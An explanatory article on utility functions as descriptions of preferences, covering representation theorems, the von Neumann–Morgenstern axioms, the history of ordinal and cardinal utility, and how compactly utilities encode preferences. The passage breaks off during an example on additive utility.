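# Utility functions as short descriptions of preferences and as rules for choosing

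## What is a utility function, and what does it say about preferences?

A utility function assigns numbers to options, with higher numbers for preferred options. Economists use utility functions to model what consumers buy, decision theorists use them to study choice under risk, and philosophers use them to spell out what makes preferences consistent. Earlier economists treated utility as a quantity of pleasure and used it to explain preferences. The modern theory starts from preferences and constructs the numbers from them, so a utility function is primarily a short description of what someone prefers. But people often speak of it as the cause of that person's choices, or as a rule to pick the option with the highest number.

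### From a ranking to numbers

Suppose Ruth ranks four holidays, with Cardiff first, then Bangkok, Dublin and Amsterdam. (The example adds a city to one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*.) Her preference relation records, for each pair of options, which one she ranks at least as high as the other. x ≽ y means that Ruth ranks x at least as high as y. If x ≽ y but not y ≽ x, she strictly prefers x. If both hold, she is indifferent. The relation describes Ruth's ranking alone, and it only compares options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) includes both features in its definition of preference. The relation doesn't imply that Cardiff is a good holiday, only that she ranks it above the other three.

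Two conditions on the record do most of the work.

A person's preferences are complete if, for any two options x and y, either x ≽ y or y ≽ x, or both. Both hold when she is indifferent between the options. Her preferences are incomplete if she cannot say, to use an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. How strong the condition is depends on what one means by a preference. If a preference is just what a person would choose, her preferences are complete as long as she has to choose something. If it is a judgement about which option is better, they may be incomplete, because she may never have judged some pairs of options.

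Transitivity requires that if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z. This seems reasonable for strict preferences but is much less obvious for ties, which it also covers. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, imagines someone who has to allocate money and thinks that about $1,000 would be right. She prefers $955 to $950, but has no sure preference between either amount and $1,080. If "no sure preference" counts as a tie, her preferences violate transitivity, because $950 ties with $1,080 and $1,080 ties with $955, but she prefers $955 to $950.

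A utility function u represents a preference relation if x ≽ y holds exactly when u(x) is at least u(y). For a finite set of options, every complete and transitive ranking has such a function. To construct one, let u(x) be the number of options y, including x itself, for which x ≽ y. In Ruth's ranking, Cardiff gets 4, Bangkok 3, Dublin 2 and Amsterdam 1. If she were indifferent between Bangkok and Dublin, both would get 3 and the other values would stay the same.

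To see that the count always works, take two options with x ≽ y. If y ≽ z for some option z, then x ≽ z by transitivity. Every option counted for y is therefore also counted for x, so u(x) ≥ u(y). Now suppose that x ≽ y fails. Then y ≽ x by completeness, so every option counted for x is also counted for y. The count for y also includes y itself, which the count for x leaves out, so u(y) > u(x). Therefore x ≽ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y), as the definition requires.

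Conversely, any ranking that numbers represent must be complete and transitive, because "at least as large as" is complete and transitive for numbers. If Ruth preferred Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam and Amsterdam to Cardiff, each city would rank at least as high as itself and one other, so the count would assign 2 to all three. This would make the cities tie even though she has strict preferences between them, and no other numbers could represent those preferences either.

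Results of this kind are called representation theorems. As the economist Mark Dean describes them in *A Representation Theorem for Utility Maximization*, they take a type of data and a model with an unobservable component, and give conditions on the data that are necessary and sufficient for the model to fit. They often include a uniqueness result, which shows how precisely the data determine the unobservable component.

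Ruth's preferences determine only the order of the numbers in her utility function, so her 4, 3, 2, 1 could just as well be 100, 7, 6, −3. Any strictly increasing transformation of the numbers preserves their order, which is all that the definition of representation uses. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lectures 1-2* gives the example of a preference for a banana over an apple, which is represented equally well by 12 and 7 or by 15 and 2. The gaps of 5 and 13 have no meaning. Economists call a utility function ordinal when only the order of its numbers has meaning.

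### A ranking that no numbers fit

The count no longer works when there are infinitely many options, because an option may rank above infinitely many others. If the options can be listed as first, second, third and so on (a countable set), we can instead go down the list and give each new option a number that places it correctly among those already numbered. The number goes above all the others, below them all, or between two neighbours, or it equals the number of an option that ties with the new one. Only finitely many options have numbers at any stage, and there is always another number between two different numbers, so we can always find one for the next option.

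On larger sets, some preferences have no utility function. Suppose Ruth compares holidays by hours of sunshine, and looks at hotel quality only when the sunshine is exactly equal. This ranking is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, turning to the second letter only when the first letters agree. Let both quantities be any real number, and write (a, b) for a holiday with sunshine a and hotel quality b.

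Dean shows in *Utility Maximization 2* that no utility function can represent this ranking. If some function u did, then u(a, 2) would be greater than u(a, 1) for every real number a, because the option (a, 2) beats (a, 1). Each a would therefore have its own interval on the number line, between u(a, 1) and u(a, 2). For any b greater than a, the option (b, 1) beats (a, 2), so the interval for b would lie wholly above the interval for a. Every interval contains a fraction, and since the intervals would not overlap, different real numbers would get different fractions. This is impossible because there are too few fractions, since one can list all the fractions but not all the real numbers.

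The ranking is complete and transitive, and it can be stated in one English sentence. *The lexicographic method in preference theory* (Mandler, 2020) credits Gerard Debreu with proving in 1954 that it has no utility function. The dictionary rule has none here because sunshine can take a continuum of values. If sunshine were measured in tenths of an hour and hotels were rated in whole stars, the options would be countable and the same rule would have a utility function.

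Debreu's condition determines which rankings have a utility function. Fishburn's version first groups tied options into classes. A utility function then exists exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive and there is a countable set of classes, called benchmarks here, such that whenever one non-benchmark class ranks above another, some benchmark lies strictly between them. For sums of money, where more is better, the fractions serve as benchmarks. Ruth's lexicographic ranking has no such set. Only options with sunshine a lie between (a, 1) and (a, 2), so at least one option with sunshine a would have to be a benchmark for every real number a, and there are uncountably many real numbers. Fishburn concedes that the condition has no simple intuitive interpretation.

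Economists often instead make the stronger and more familiar assumption that preferences are continuous, meaning that a strict preference survives a small enough change in either option. *Continuous Representations of Preferences by Means of Two Continuous Functions* (2024) gives Debreu's corresponding theorem that, on a broad class of spaces, including bundles of goods in real-number quantities, every continuous, complete and transitive ranking has a continuous utility function. The lexicographic ranking is not continuous. It places a holiday with a dreadful hotel above one with a good hotel if the first has even a second more sunshine, but the preference reverses when the two have equal sunshine.

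### Preferences over lotteries

Ordinal utilities don't show how strongly someone prefers one option to another. Ruth may think Bangkok nearly as good as Cardiff, or barely better than Dublin, and 4, 3, 2, 1 fits either case. Averaging ordinal utilities doesn't make sense either, because the result depends on which numbers we choose to represent the order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two pairs of options, where the first pair has ordinal utilities 2 and 4 and the second has 0 and 5. An even chance of either option in the first pair averages 3, against 2.5 for the second. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps all four options in the same order but raises the second pair's average to 5, above the first pair's.

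The remedy is to record more preferences. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and its expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences over lotteries can be represented by comparing expected utilities. Such preferences must satisfy four axioms, in which A, B and C may be sure outcomes or lotteries.

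1. Completeness. For any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
2. Transitivity. If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
3. Continuity. If C ≽ B ≽ A, there is a probability p at which the person is indifferent between B and a lottery that gives C with probability p and A otherwise.
4. Independence. For any A, B and C, and any probability p above 0, A ≽ B if and only if the lottery "A with probability p, otherwise C" ≽ the lottery "B with probability p, otherwise C".

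Continuity here concerns probabilities, and it excludes outcomes so bad that no chance of them would be worth taking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many people think they would accept no risk of death for $10, yet would cross a road, which carries some risk, to pick up a $10 bill. Independence means that whatever two lotteries share makes no difference to how they compare. Suppose Ruth is choosing between two lotteries decided by a coin toss. Tails sends her to Amsterdam in both, while heads sends her to Bangkok in one and Dublin in the other. If she prefers Bangkok to Dublin, independence requires her to prefer the lottery that includes Bangkok. The "if and only if" in this axiom, which the LessWrong reference page *VNM Theorem* also uses, means that a strict preference can't become a tie when the same third option is added to both lotteries.

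The theorem concerns a person's preferences over all lotteries on a finite set of outcomes, including lotteries whose prizes are other lotteries. We assume she treats such a compound lottery as equal to the simple one with the same overall probabilities. Her preferences then satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u on the outcomes such that L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) is at least EU(M). The function u is unique up to its scale and zero point.

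### Finding Ruth's numbers

The proof is easiest to follow by working through how one would measure a utility. Suppose Ruth can choose between Bangkok for certain and a ticket that gives her Cardiff, her favourite, with probability p, and otherwise Amsterdam, her least favourite. She takes the ticket when p is close to 1 and Bangkok when p is close to 0. Continuity guarantees that she is indifferent at some p, and independence guarantees that there is only one such p, since it makes a ticket with a higher chance of Cardiff strictly better. If that p is 3/4, and we set u(Cardiff) = 1 and u(Amsterdam) = 0, the ticket has expected utility 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4, so u(Bangkok) must also be 3/4. Likewise, if she is indifferent between Dublin and a ticket with a 1/10 chance of Cardiff, u(Dublin) is 1/10.

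These answers determine all her other preferences over lotteries on the four cities. One such lottery is an even chance of Bangkok or Dublin. By Independence, she is indifferent to replacing Bangkok with its matching ticket, which gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, and Dublin with its own, which gives a 1/10 chance. Her overall chance of Cardiff is then 1/2 × 0.75 + 1/2 × 0.1 = 0.425, which is also the expected utility of the original lottery. The same substitution turns any lottery into a single ticket whose chance of Cardiff equals the lottery's expected utility, and she prefers tickets with a higher chance of Cardiff. She would therefore trade the even chance of Bangkok or Dublin for an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam, which has an expected utility of 0.5.

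The choice of 0 and 1 for the two ends of the scale was arbitrary. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, then Bangkok is 4, three quarters of the way from 1 to 5. Each new number is the old one times 4, plus 1.

| | Count | Another ordinal version | From gambles | From gambles, times 4 plus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiff | 4 | 100 | 1 | 5 |
| Bangkok | 3 | 7 | 0.75 | 4 |
| Dublin | 2 | 6 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
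| Amsterdam | 1 | −3 | 0 | 1 |

All four columns represent her ranking of the cities. Only the last two also represent her preferences over lotteries, and they do so equally well. "Unique up to scale and zero point" means that any other column that represents both can be made from either of these by multiplying every number by a positive constant and then adding a constant. Celsius converts to Fahrenheit in the same way. Squaring the numbers would keep the cities in order but would no longer represent her preferences over lotteries, because Bangkok would drop to about 0.56 while the ticket she likes exactly as much would stay at 0.75.

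Every permitted change preserves the ratios between differences in utility. The difference between Amsterdam and Bangkok is three times the difference between Bangkok and Cardiff in both of the last two columns (0.75 against 0.25, and 3 against 1). The same ratio is two in the first column and about a tenth in the second, but neither of those figures has any meaning. A utility function is called cardinal if its ratios of differences are meaningful.

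That is more than an ordinal function contains, but less than the word "utility" suggests. We can't conclude that Bangkok is "three quarters as good" as Cardiff, because the last column represents the same preferences and would make it four fifths as good. The philosopher Lara Buchak notes in *Decision Theory* that features such as the zero point do not count as real facts about a person's utilities. We also can't compare two people's numbers. Ruth and a friend might agree on every lottery even if she would love living in Cardiff and he would only dislike it less than the other options. Philosophers disagree about whether the 3-to-1 ratio measures anything in Ruth's mind beyond her attitude to these gambles. On the view that Buchak calls formalism, it does not, and utility is only a convenient way to represent preferences. Psychological realists hold that utility corresponds to something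 like strength of desire.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities as given. Outside casinos, people mostly have to judge the probabilities themselves, and in 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a theorem for that case. Under his theorem, if Ruth's preferences among acts whose results depend on, say, the weather satisfy a longer list of axioms than von Neumann and Morgenstern's, they determine both a utility function and a probability function for her.

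### Three questions behind the word "descriptive"

Economists use expected utility theory "to explain, predict, and prescribe choices", as Stefánsson writes in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*. These three purposes are easy to confuse because the same formula serves them all. The word "descriptive" makes them even easier to confuse, because writers apply it to different things.

In the descriptive sense, which matters most here, saying that Ruth's utilities are 1, 0.75, 0.1 and 0 only describes her preferences: she ranks the cities in this order and is indifferent between Bangkok and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff. A utility function can describe foolish preferences, or preferences that nobody holds, as when a textbook gives a utility function for an imaginary consumer.

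Whether any such function fits real people's preferences is an empirical question, and the fit is often poor. Psychologists and many philosophers call the study of this "descriptive decision theory", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Descriptive Decision Theory* reviews the best-known empirical failures of expected utility. In *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026) observe that individuals often deviate from the conditions of rationality. Some of the models they survey add random noise to the utilities, and others allow for people who cannot tell two close options apart. Such deviations are evidence against the claim that people satisfy the axioms, but not against the theorem, which concerns only what follows if they do.

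A utility function can also be read prescriptively, as a rule that its owner should choose the option with the highest number. Buchak distinguishes this normative use of the theory from the psychologists' use and from a third, interpretive use, in which philosophers infer a person's beliefs and desires from her actions. By the theorem, a person satisfies the axioms if and only if a utility function represents her preferences, but a reason to satisfy the axioms would have to come from somewhere else. For example, a gambler who would rather lose his house than leave the table can satisfy all four axioms. A utility function then represents his preferences exactly, with a higher number for losing the house than for leaving the table, but this doesn't settle whether he ought to stay.

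## How did utility come to mean a description of preferences?

The utility functions that economists construct from preferences have always described only those preferences. But the idea of utility is about two centuries older than this construction, and it used to mean something people got out of goods, such as satisfaction or pleasure. Economists gradually removed this meaning between 1892 and 1950. The parts they removed explain why many of them thought, in 1944, that von Neumann and Morgenstern were restoring the old meaning.

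### Bernoulli's rule

Early eighteenth-century mathematicians valued a gamble at its expected winnings, the average of the prizes weighted by probability. Nicolas Bernoulli, a law professor at Basel, described a game for which this gives an absurd answer. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul one ducat if that happens on the first throw, two if on the second, four if on the third, and so on. The game is half as likely to end on each throw as on the one before, but the prize is twice as large, so every possible throw adds half a ducat to the expected winnings, which are therefore infinite. Yet Nicolas thought any reasonable man would gladly sell Paul's place for twenty ducats.

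His cousin Daniel Bernoulli (1954), in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, first printed in Latin in 1738, replaced the ducats with their utility. He assumed that a small gain is worth less to people the more they already own, in inverse proportion. A gain of dx to someone with wealth x then adds b dx/x to his utility, where b is a constant. Summing these small gains from a starting wealth of a gives

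u(x) = b log(x/a)

so every doubling of wealth adds the same amount. A gamble is worth whatever sure gain would add as much utility as the gamble adds on average. Paul's place is then worth about three ducats if he owns ten, and about six if he owns a thousand.

Bernoulli used the formula to give advice. In one example, Caius, a merchant in Petersburg, has goods at sea that will bring him 10,000 rubles if they arrive. Five ships in a hundred sink on that route, and insurance costs 800 rubles, well above the average loss of 500. Bernoulli calculates that Caius should insure if his other wealth is below 5,043 rubles and should not if it is above. He also concludes that anyone who stakes part of his fortune on a fair game "acts irrationally". A man with 100 ducats who bets 50 on a fair coin exchanges his 100 ducats for a prospect worth √(50 × 150), which is less than 87 ducats.

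Bernoulli derives the logarithm from a hypothesis about how money benefits people, not from Caius's preferences, and then uses it to work out what Caius ought to prefer. Buchak points out that the resulting norm assumes everyone has the same utility function. Bernoulli knew there were exceptions but set them aside as rare. For example, a rich prisoner who needs 2,000 more ducats to buy his freedom may value them more than a poorer man would.

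The mathematician Gabriel Cramer, in a 1728 letter that Bernoulli prints at the end of his paper, came a little closer to fitting a function to what people do. He first supposed that sums above 2²⁴ ducats give no extra pleasure, which made the game worth 13 ducats. He then supposed that satisfaction is proportional to the square root of the money, which made the game worth about 2.9 ducats, and he thought this closer to the ordinary person's valuation. But he was still estimating how much satisfaction money gives, and he used that estimate to explain why nobody would pay twenty ducats to play.

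Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, wrote in 1789 that pain and pleasure determine what we shall do and point out what we ought to do. Utility was therefore both a cause of choice and a standard for judging it. Hammond recalls in *Rationality in Economics* that Bentham wanted to maximise the sum of pleasure minus pain over all individuals. Calculating that sum requires a common unit for different people's pleasures. In 1871 the economist William Stanley Jevons built a theory of prices on the same psychology. In his theory, a buyer divides his money so that the last penny spent on each good brings the same pleasure. On this view, people prefer one thing to another because it gives them more utility.

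### Removing the quantity of pleasure

But nobody could measure the pleasure. The American economist Irving Fisher criticised the use of measurable pleasure in 1892, and the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto did so in the following decade. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pareto argued that without an accurate way to measure pleasure, social scientists should say only which of two options ranks higher. This reversed the order of explanation, because economists now derived utility from preferences.

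Fisher and Pareto had stopped treating utility as a quantity of pleasure, but economists still reasoned with marginal utility, the extra utility from one more unit of a good. In 1934 John Hicks and Roy Allen showed that economists could do without marginal utility. Suppose a man has 2 cups of tea and 6 biscuits, and multiplying the two amounts gives a utility function for his preferences. The logarithm of that product, or its square, would rank every combination of tea and biscuits in the same order. But the three functions have very different marginal utilities. For example, one more cup of tea adds 6 to the product and 180 to its square.

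| Utility function | Marginal utility of tea | Marginal utility of biscuits | Ratio | As he gets more tea, its marginal utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea × biscuits | 6 | 2 | 3 | stays the same |
| log(tea × biscuits) | 1/2 | 1/6 | 3 | falls |
| (tea × biscuits)² | 144 | 48 | 3 | rises |

Only the ratio of the two marginal utilities stays the same throughout, because any smooth increasing transformation multiplies both by the same factor, which cancels. The ratio also has a meaning that doesn't depend on pleasure. It is the rate at which the man would trade small amounts of tea for biscuits, which here is three biscuits a cup. Economists call this ratio the marginal rate of substitution, and Hicks and Allen kept only that.

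Jevons had relied on the principle that each further cup of tea adds less pleasure than the one before. The last column of the table shows that this principle can't be stated in an ordinal theory, since it is true of one function and false of two others that represent the same preferences. Hicks and Allen instead assumed that the more tea a man has relative to biscuits, the fewer biscuits he will give up for another cup. The Mises Institute's *III. Utility Theory* criticizes economists of this school for discarding the concept of utility along with its measurement.

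Hicks and Allen kept some psychology in their theory. They assumed that people act purposefully, and they still treated a preference as a person's own evaluation of her options.

### Replacing preferences with purchases

Paul Samuelson wanted to remove that as well. In 1938 he proposed to "start anew", "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He started from what a consumer buys at given prices and with a given budget. His main condition, which became known as the weak axiom of revealed preference, was that if she buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she never buys the second when she could have afforded the first. The axiom doesn't refer to feelings or judgements, and anyone with the receipts and a list of prices could check it.

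Samuelson had overlooked a difficulty that arises with three or more goods. Suppose a shopper has two coins a day and buys one drink.

| | Tea | Coffee | Milk | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 | 1 | 3 | tea |
| Tuesday | 3 | 2 | 1 | coffee |
| Wednesday | 1 | 3 | 2 | milk |

On Monday she buys tea when she could have bought coffee. On Tuesday she buys coffee when she could have bought milk, and on Wednesday she buys milk when she could have bought tea. No two of these days violate the weak axiom. For instance, she passes over coffee on Monday and buys it on Tuesday, but on Tuesday tea costs three coins and she can't afford it. Yet if each purchase shows a strict preference, her preferences form a cycle, and no utility function can represent them.

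In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker strengthened the axiom to exclude circles of any length. He showed that a consumer whose purchases satisfy the stronger condition buys exactly what someone maximising a utility function would buy. The converse is easier to show, since someone who always buys the affordable bundle with the highest utility can't create such a circle. Samuelson's completed theory therefore has the same implications for what consumers buy as the ordinal theory of Hicks and Allen. Although Samuelson had tried to get rid of utility functions, his approach led to a way to recover them from consumers' purchases.

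This is good evidence that a utility function describes preferences, because the function adds no information to a set of consistent purchases. It is weaker evidence for Samuelson's view that preferences are defined by choice, because two theories can predict the same purchases and still differ on whether anything in the shopper's mind lies behind them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most economists did not adopt his definition, and he may later have changed his mind.

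Economists had also come to require less of a rational consumer. Bentham's followers expected her to maximise a particular quantity, but after Houthakker she only had to be consistent. Hammond objects that consistency can't be enough to make someone rational, since a person could consistently minimise whatever it is rational to maximise.

### Why measurable utility seemed to come back

*Expected utility* (Quiggin, 2002) describes how von Neumann and Morgenstern revived a cardinal version of utility just after economists had eliminated the concept, apparently for good. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), von Neumann and Morgenstern predict that many economists will see their numerical utility as a step back from the more cautious method of indifference curves, which join the bundles a consumer ranks equally. But they accept the ordinalists' starting point, writing that the only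 thing given immediately is a person's sense of preferring one object to another, and that this alone shows which utility is greater but not by how much.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought economists had been too quick to declare that utility could never be more than a ranking. Their model for going beyond a ranking was the history of heat. People could once tell only that one body felt warmer than another, and any numbers that put warmer bodies above cooler ones would have served as temperatures. Experiments with gases then narrowed the choice until only the zero and the unit were arbitrary, and thermodynamics later fixed the zero. How much numbers can express about a quantity beyond a ranking therefore depends on which relations and operations people can observe, and that can change.

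Pareto had already noticed that utility differences could be measured if a person could say when two of them are equal, for example that the step from milk to coffee is as large as the step from coffee to tea. Von Neumann and Morgenstern rejected this as a foundation because they did not think reproducible observations could establish such equalities.

They used lotteries instead, so that a person only has to say which of two options he would rather have, without comparing the sizes of two preferences. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, and he can choose between a cup of coffee and a glass that is equally likely to contain tea or milk. If he chooses the coffee, they count his preference for coffee over milk as larger than his preference for tea over coffee. If his utility is 1 for tea and 0 for milk, it must then be above 1/2 for coffee.

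Von Neumann and Morgenstern assume only that people can combine imagined events with probabilities, and that preferences over the combinations obey the axioms. They call it "a complete misunderstanding" to think they assumed from the outset that one preference can exceed another. They remark that their result comes close to defining a person's numerical utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". In other words, utility is whatever quantity makes it correct to rank lotteries by its average. They say that Bernoulli's proposal likewise amounts to defining utility as the logarithm of a person's money, although Bernoulli had argued for the logarithm from what money does for people.

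Von Neumann and Morgenstern discuss a limitation of their definition. Someone might enjoy or dislike taking a chance for its own sake, and an average of the prizes leaves that out. They reply that no one can formulate a separate "utility of gambling" within the axioms without contradiction. The axiom that comes closest to excluding it treats a two-stage lottery as equal to a single lottery with the same overall probabilities. A person who enjoys the suspense of a second draw would violate this axiom. Von Neumann and Morgenstern defend it as plausible unless economists adopt a much more refined psychology than the one economists had at the time.

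They also claim that anyone who accepts indifference curves has little reason to object. Indifference curves already require a person to be able to compare any two options, and they argue that assuming options can be combined with probabilities is safer still. This argument is a little too quick, because their axioms apply to utilities rather than to the events themselves. They therefore assume, before stating any axiom, that two events of equal utility are interchangeable inside a lottery, which is a large part of what the independence axiom requires. Małecka (2019) points out in *The normative decision theory in economics* that the independence axiom does not appear in their list and that other economists proposed it separately. An ordinalist could accept a complete ranking of drinks, and even of lotteries over drinks, and still doubt that equally good drinks can always replace each other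 in a lottery.

### The dispute of the 1950s

Economists argued about these numbers for more than a decade. Bernoulli's name came up so often that in 1954 the journal *Econometrica* published the first English translation of his paper. That February Dennis Robertson, a Cambridge economist who still defended the old measurable utility, gave a lecture in Sheffield, later translated into Spanish as *La utilidad y ¿que mas?* (1956). He listed three aspects of the subject still under lively discussion, beginning with the theory of consumer choice under certainty. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) quotes Samuelson's remark, written after Robertson's death, that Robertson could almost make you believe in "such absurd things as cardinal utility". By then Samuelson had himself been defending expected utility theory, which uses cardinal utilities, for more than ten years.

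Daniel Ellsberg argued in "Classic and Current Notions of 'Measurable Utility'" (1954) that there is no contradiction if the word "utility" has two meanings. Earlier economists thought of utility as a quantity of satisfaction. They believed a person could judge by introspection how much satisfaction something gave, and how much more it gave than something else. Von Neumann and Morgenstern obtained their numbers from choices between gambles. The two procedures need not give the same result.

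Ruth's holidays show how utility measured from gambles can differ from strength of feeling. Her gambles put Bangkok at 0.75 on a scale from Amsterdam at 0 to Cardiff at 1. Suppose we also ask how strongly she feels about the cities, and she puts Bangkok at 0.6 between the same endpoints. She may dislike risk, and so want a higher chance of Cardiff before she gives up a certain trip to Bangkok. Both scales put the cities in the same order. If a person has both kinds of scale, *The Ordinal Utility Under Uncertainty and the Measure of Risk Aversion* shows that the von Neumann–Morgenstern numbers must be an increasing function of the numbers for intensity. That function need not be a straight line, so we can't use the gambles to check Ruth's 0.6. According to *Utility, Von Neumann-Morgenstern*, this utility is cardinal only in connection with the probabilities in lotteries.

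William Baumol went further in "The Cardinal Which is Ordinal" (1958). He wrote, in a passage that Econlib quotes, that the von Neumann–Morgenstern index "turns out to be just an ordinal measure" in the sense that mattered to the older economists. The index ranks lotteries but doesn't measure how satisfying they are.

Utility numbers are unique up to scale and zero point only once we have decided to combine them by plain averaging. Ranking lotteries by the average of Ruth's squared utilities would misrepresent her preferences. But if we took the square roots of those squares before averaging, an even chance of Bangkok or Dublin would come to 0.425 again, and every lottery would keep its place. Bernoulli's paper already contains an example of changing the numbers and the rule together. His final rule for valuing a gamble is to multiply the possible fortunes together and take a root, as in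 √(50 × 150). This rule uses only amounts of money, and it ranks gambles exactly as averaging the logarithms does.

The cardinal numbers are still useful. Milton Friedman and Savage used them in 1948 to explain why the same people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. They proposed, as an empirical hypothesis, that the utility curve for income flattens, then steepens, then flattens again, so that people avoid some risks and seek others. These bends would mean nothing on an ordinal scale, as with the marginal utility of tea, but they describe which risks people take when the scale is constructed from gambles.

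### Axioms as norms, numbers as descriptions

The same economists often held that rational people should satisfy the axioms. This recommendation differed from Bernoulli's advice to Caius, though it can look like a return to it.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern wanted a theory of rational behaviour that would give each participant in an economy a set of rules for how to act in every situation, including those in which others act irrationally. These rules concern how to play, given what the players want. Małecka notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern did not intend the axioms for utility as norms people ought to follow. That interpretation came from others, including Savage, Samuelson and Jacob Marschak, who regarded the axioms as conditions for rational behaviour under risk. Marschak asked in the title of a 1953 paper why statisticians and businessmen "should" maximise Bernoulli's "moral expectation".

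Savage at first valued expected utility theory for its simplicity, its fit with behaviour and its appeal as a norm, but after exchanges with Samuelson he defended it mainly as a norm. Some historians date a general turn towards the normative reading to the years after a 1952 conference in Paris, where Maurice Allais presented choices that did not fit the theory. Others, Małecka reports, find that the descriptive and normative readings coexisted almost from the beginning. Samuelson's case supports the second view, because he was defending the theory as a norm before the conference.

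Baumol opposed expected utility as a norm in 1951, but Samuelson and Marschak convinced him that the axioms were "attributes of rationality". He also denied that the index measured satisfaction. These views are compatible because the axioms restrict how a person's preferences fit together, and the utility numbers then represent preferences that satisfy them. Buchak concludes that if utility is just a way of representing preferences, as formalists think, the only norm they can sensibly state is that preferences should satisfy the axioms. Suppose Ruth preferred Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Dublin and Dublin to Cardiff. Marschak could tell her to change at least one of those preferences, but he couldn't use her utilities to tell her which one, because no utility function can represent preferences that form a cycle.

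## How much shorter is a utility function than the preferences it states?

Excluding cycles also makes preferences shorter to write down. Ruth's four cities form six pairs. If she is never indifferent, each pair has two possible answers, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible sets of answers. Only 24 of these are rankings, one for each order of the cities, and the other 40 contain a cycle. Once we know her preferences are transitive, we only have to specify one of 24 possibilities rather than one of 64.

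A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and picking out one of M possibilities takes log₂ M bits. Ten options have 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, so a strict ranking of them takes log₂(10!), or about 22 bits. Recording the preference between each pair of options separately takes 45 bits, one for each of the 45 pairs.

| Options | Bits to record every comparison | Bits for a strict ranking |
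|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 45 | 22 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 525 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 8,529 |

Allowing ties makes little difference. If Ruth can be indifferent between two options, each of the 45 comparisons has three possible answers, and recording them all takes 71 bits. But there are only about 102 million ways to rank ten options with ties, so specifying one takes 27 bits.

This saving comes from transitivity, and a bare table of utilities adds nothing to it. Writing a number from 1 to 10 beside each of ten options takes about 33 bits, more than the 22 needed for a strict ranking, because the notation also allows options to share a number. A list of the ten names in order would give the same ranking.

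The bit counts also set a minimum number of questions we must ask Ruth. Each comparison gives at most one bit, so no method can guarantee a ranking of ten options in fewer than 22 comparisons. A simple method comes close. We take the options one at a time and compare each with the middle option of those already in order, then with the middle of whichever half it belongs in, and so on until it has a place. This takes at most 25 comparisons for ten options and at most 573 for a hundred, and we infer the other answers by transitivity. But one mistaken answer can put an option in the wrong place relative to many others. The full record of 4,950 answers for a hundred options would reveal such a mistake as a cycle, unless the two options were neighbours in the ranking.

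### Two numbers for all of Ruth's gambles

The saving is much larger for lotteries. Once we know that Cardiff is Ruth's favourite city and Amsterdam her least favourite, her preferences over every lottery on the four cities follow from two numbers, 0.75 for Bangkok and 0.1 for Dublin. With n outcomes we need n − 2 numbers, because the best and worst outcomes get 1 and 0 by convention.

There are infinitely many lotteries, so no list could contain all these preferences. Even if probabilities must be whole percentages, there are 176,851 lotteries on four cities and about 15.6 billion pairs of them. Transitivity alone reduces the preferences over these pairs to a ranking, which still takes about 2.8 million bits. The rest of the saving comes mostly from the independence axiom, which lets us replace each city with its matching ticket.

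A number with endless decimals would take infinitely many bits to write down, so in practice we have to round. If we round the utilities of Bangkok and Dublin to two decimal places, each is off by at most 0.005. The expected utility of a lottery is an average of utilities, so it is also off by at most 0.005. Rounding can therefore change a comparison only when the two expected utilities are within 0.01 of each other. The two rounded numbers together take about 13 bits.

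### Adding up attributes

Most options people choose between are combinations of attributes. A holiday has attributes such as price, length, hotel and climate, and ten attributes with five levels each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 possible holidays. Lang observes in *Compact preference representation and combinatorial vote* that such sets are much too large for anyone to list the options with their ranks or utilities. Specifying an arbitrary strict ranking of these holidays would take about 213 million bits.

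An additive utility function is a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute:

u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + u₁₀(x₁₀)

An additive utility function needs only 50 numbers, one for each level of each attribute, and only 39 of them are free. Adding a constant to all five numbers for climate raises every holiday's total equally, so it changes no comparison. We can therefore set the lowest number for each attribute to 0, which fixes ten numbers, and choosing a unit fixes one more. At 16 bits each, the remaining 39 take 624 bits.

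This works only if Ruth's preferences meet a demanding condition called preferential independence. If she prefers one of two holidays with the same climate, she must still prefer it when the climate of both changes in the same way. The same must hold for every other attribute and every group of attributes. Debreu proved in 1960 that this condition is enough for an additive function if preferences are continuous, each attribute varies continuously, and at least three attributes matter to the person.

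With two attributes, or with only a few levels of each, preferential independence is not enough. Suppose Ruth always likes more sunshine and a better hotel, and has these preferences:

- 6 hours of sun with a 2-star hotel over 4 hours with 3 stars
- 8 hours with 3 stars over 6 hours with 4 stars
- 4 hours with 4 stars over 8 hours with 2 stars

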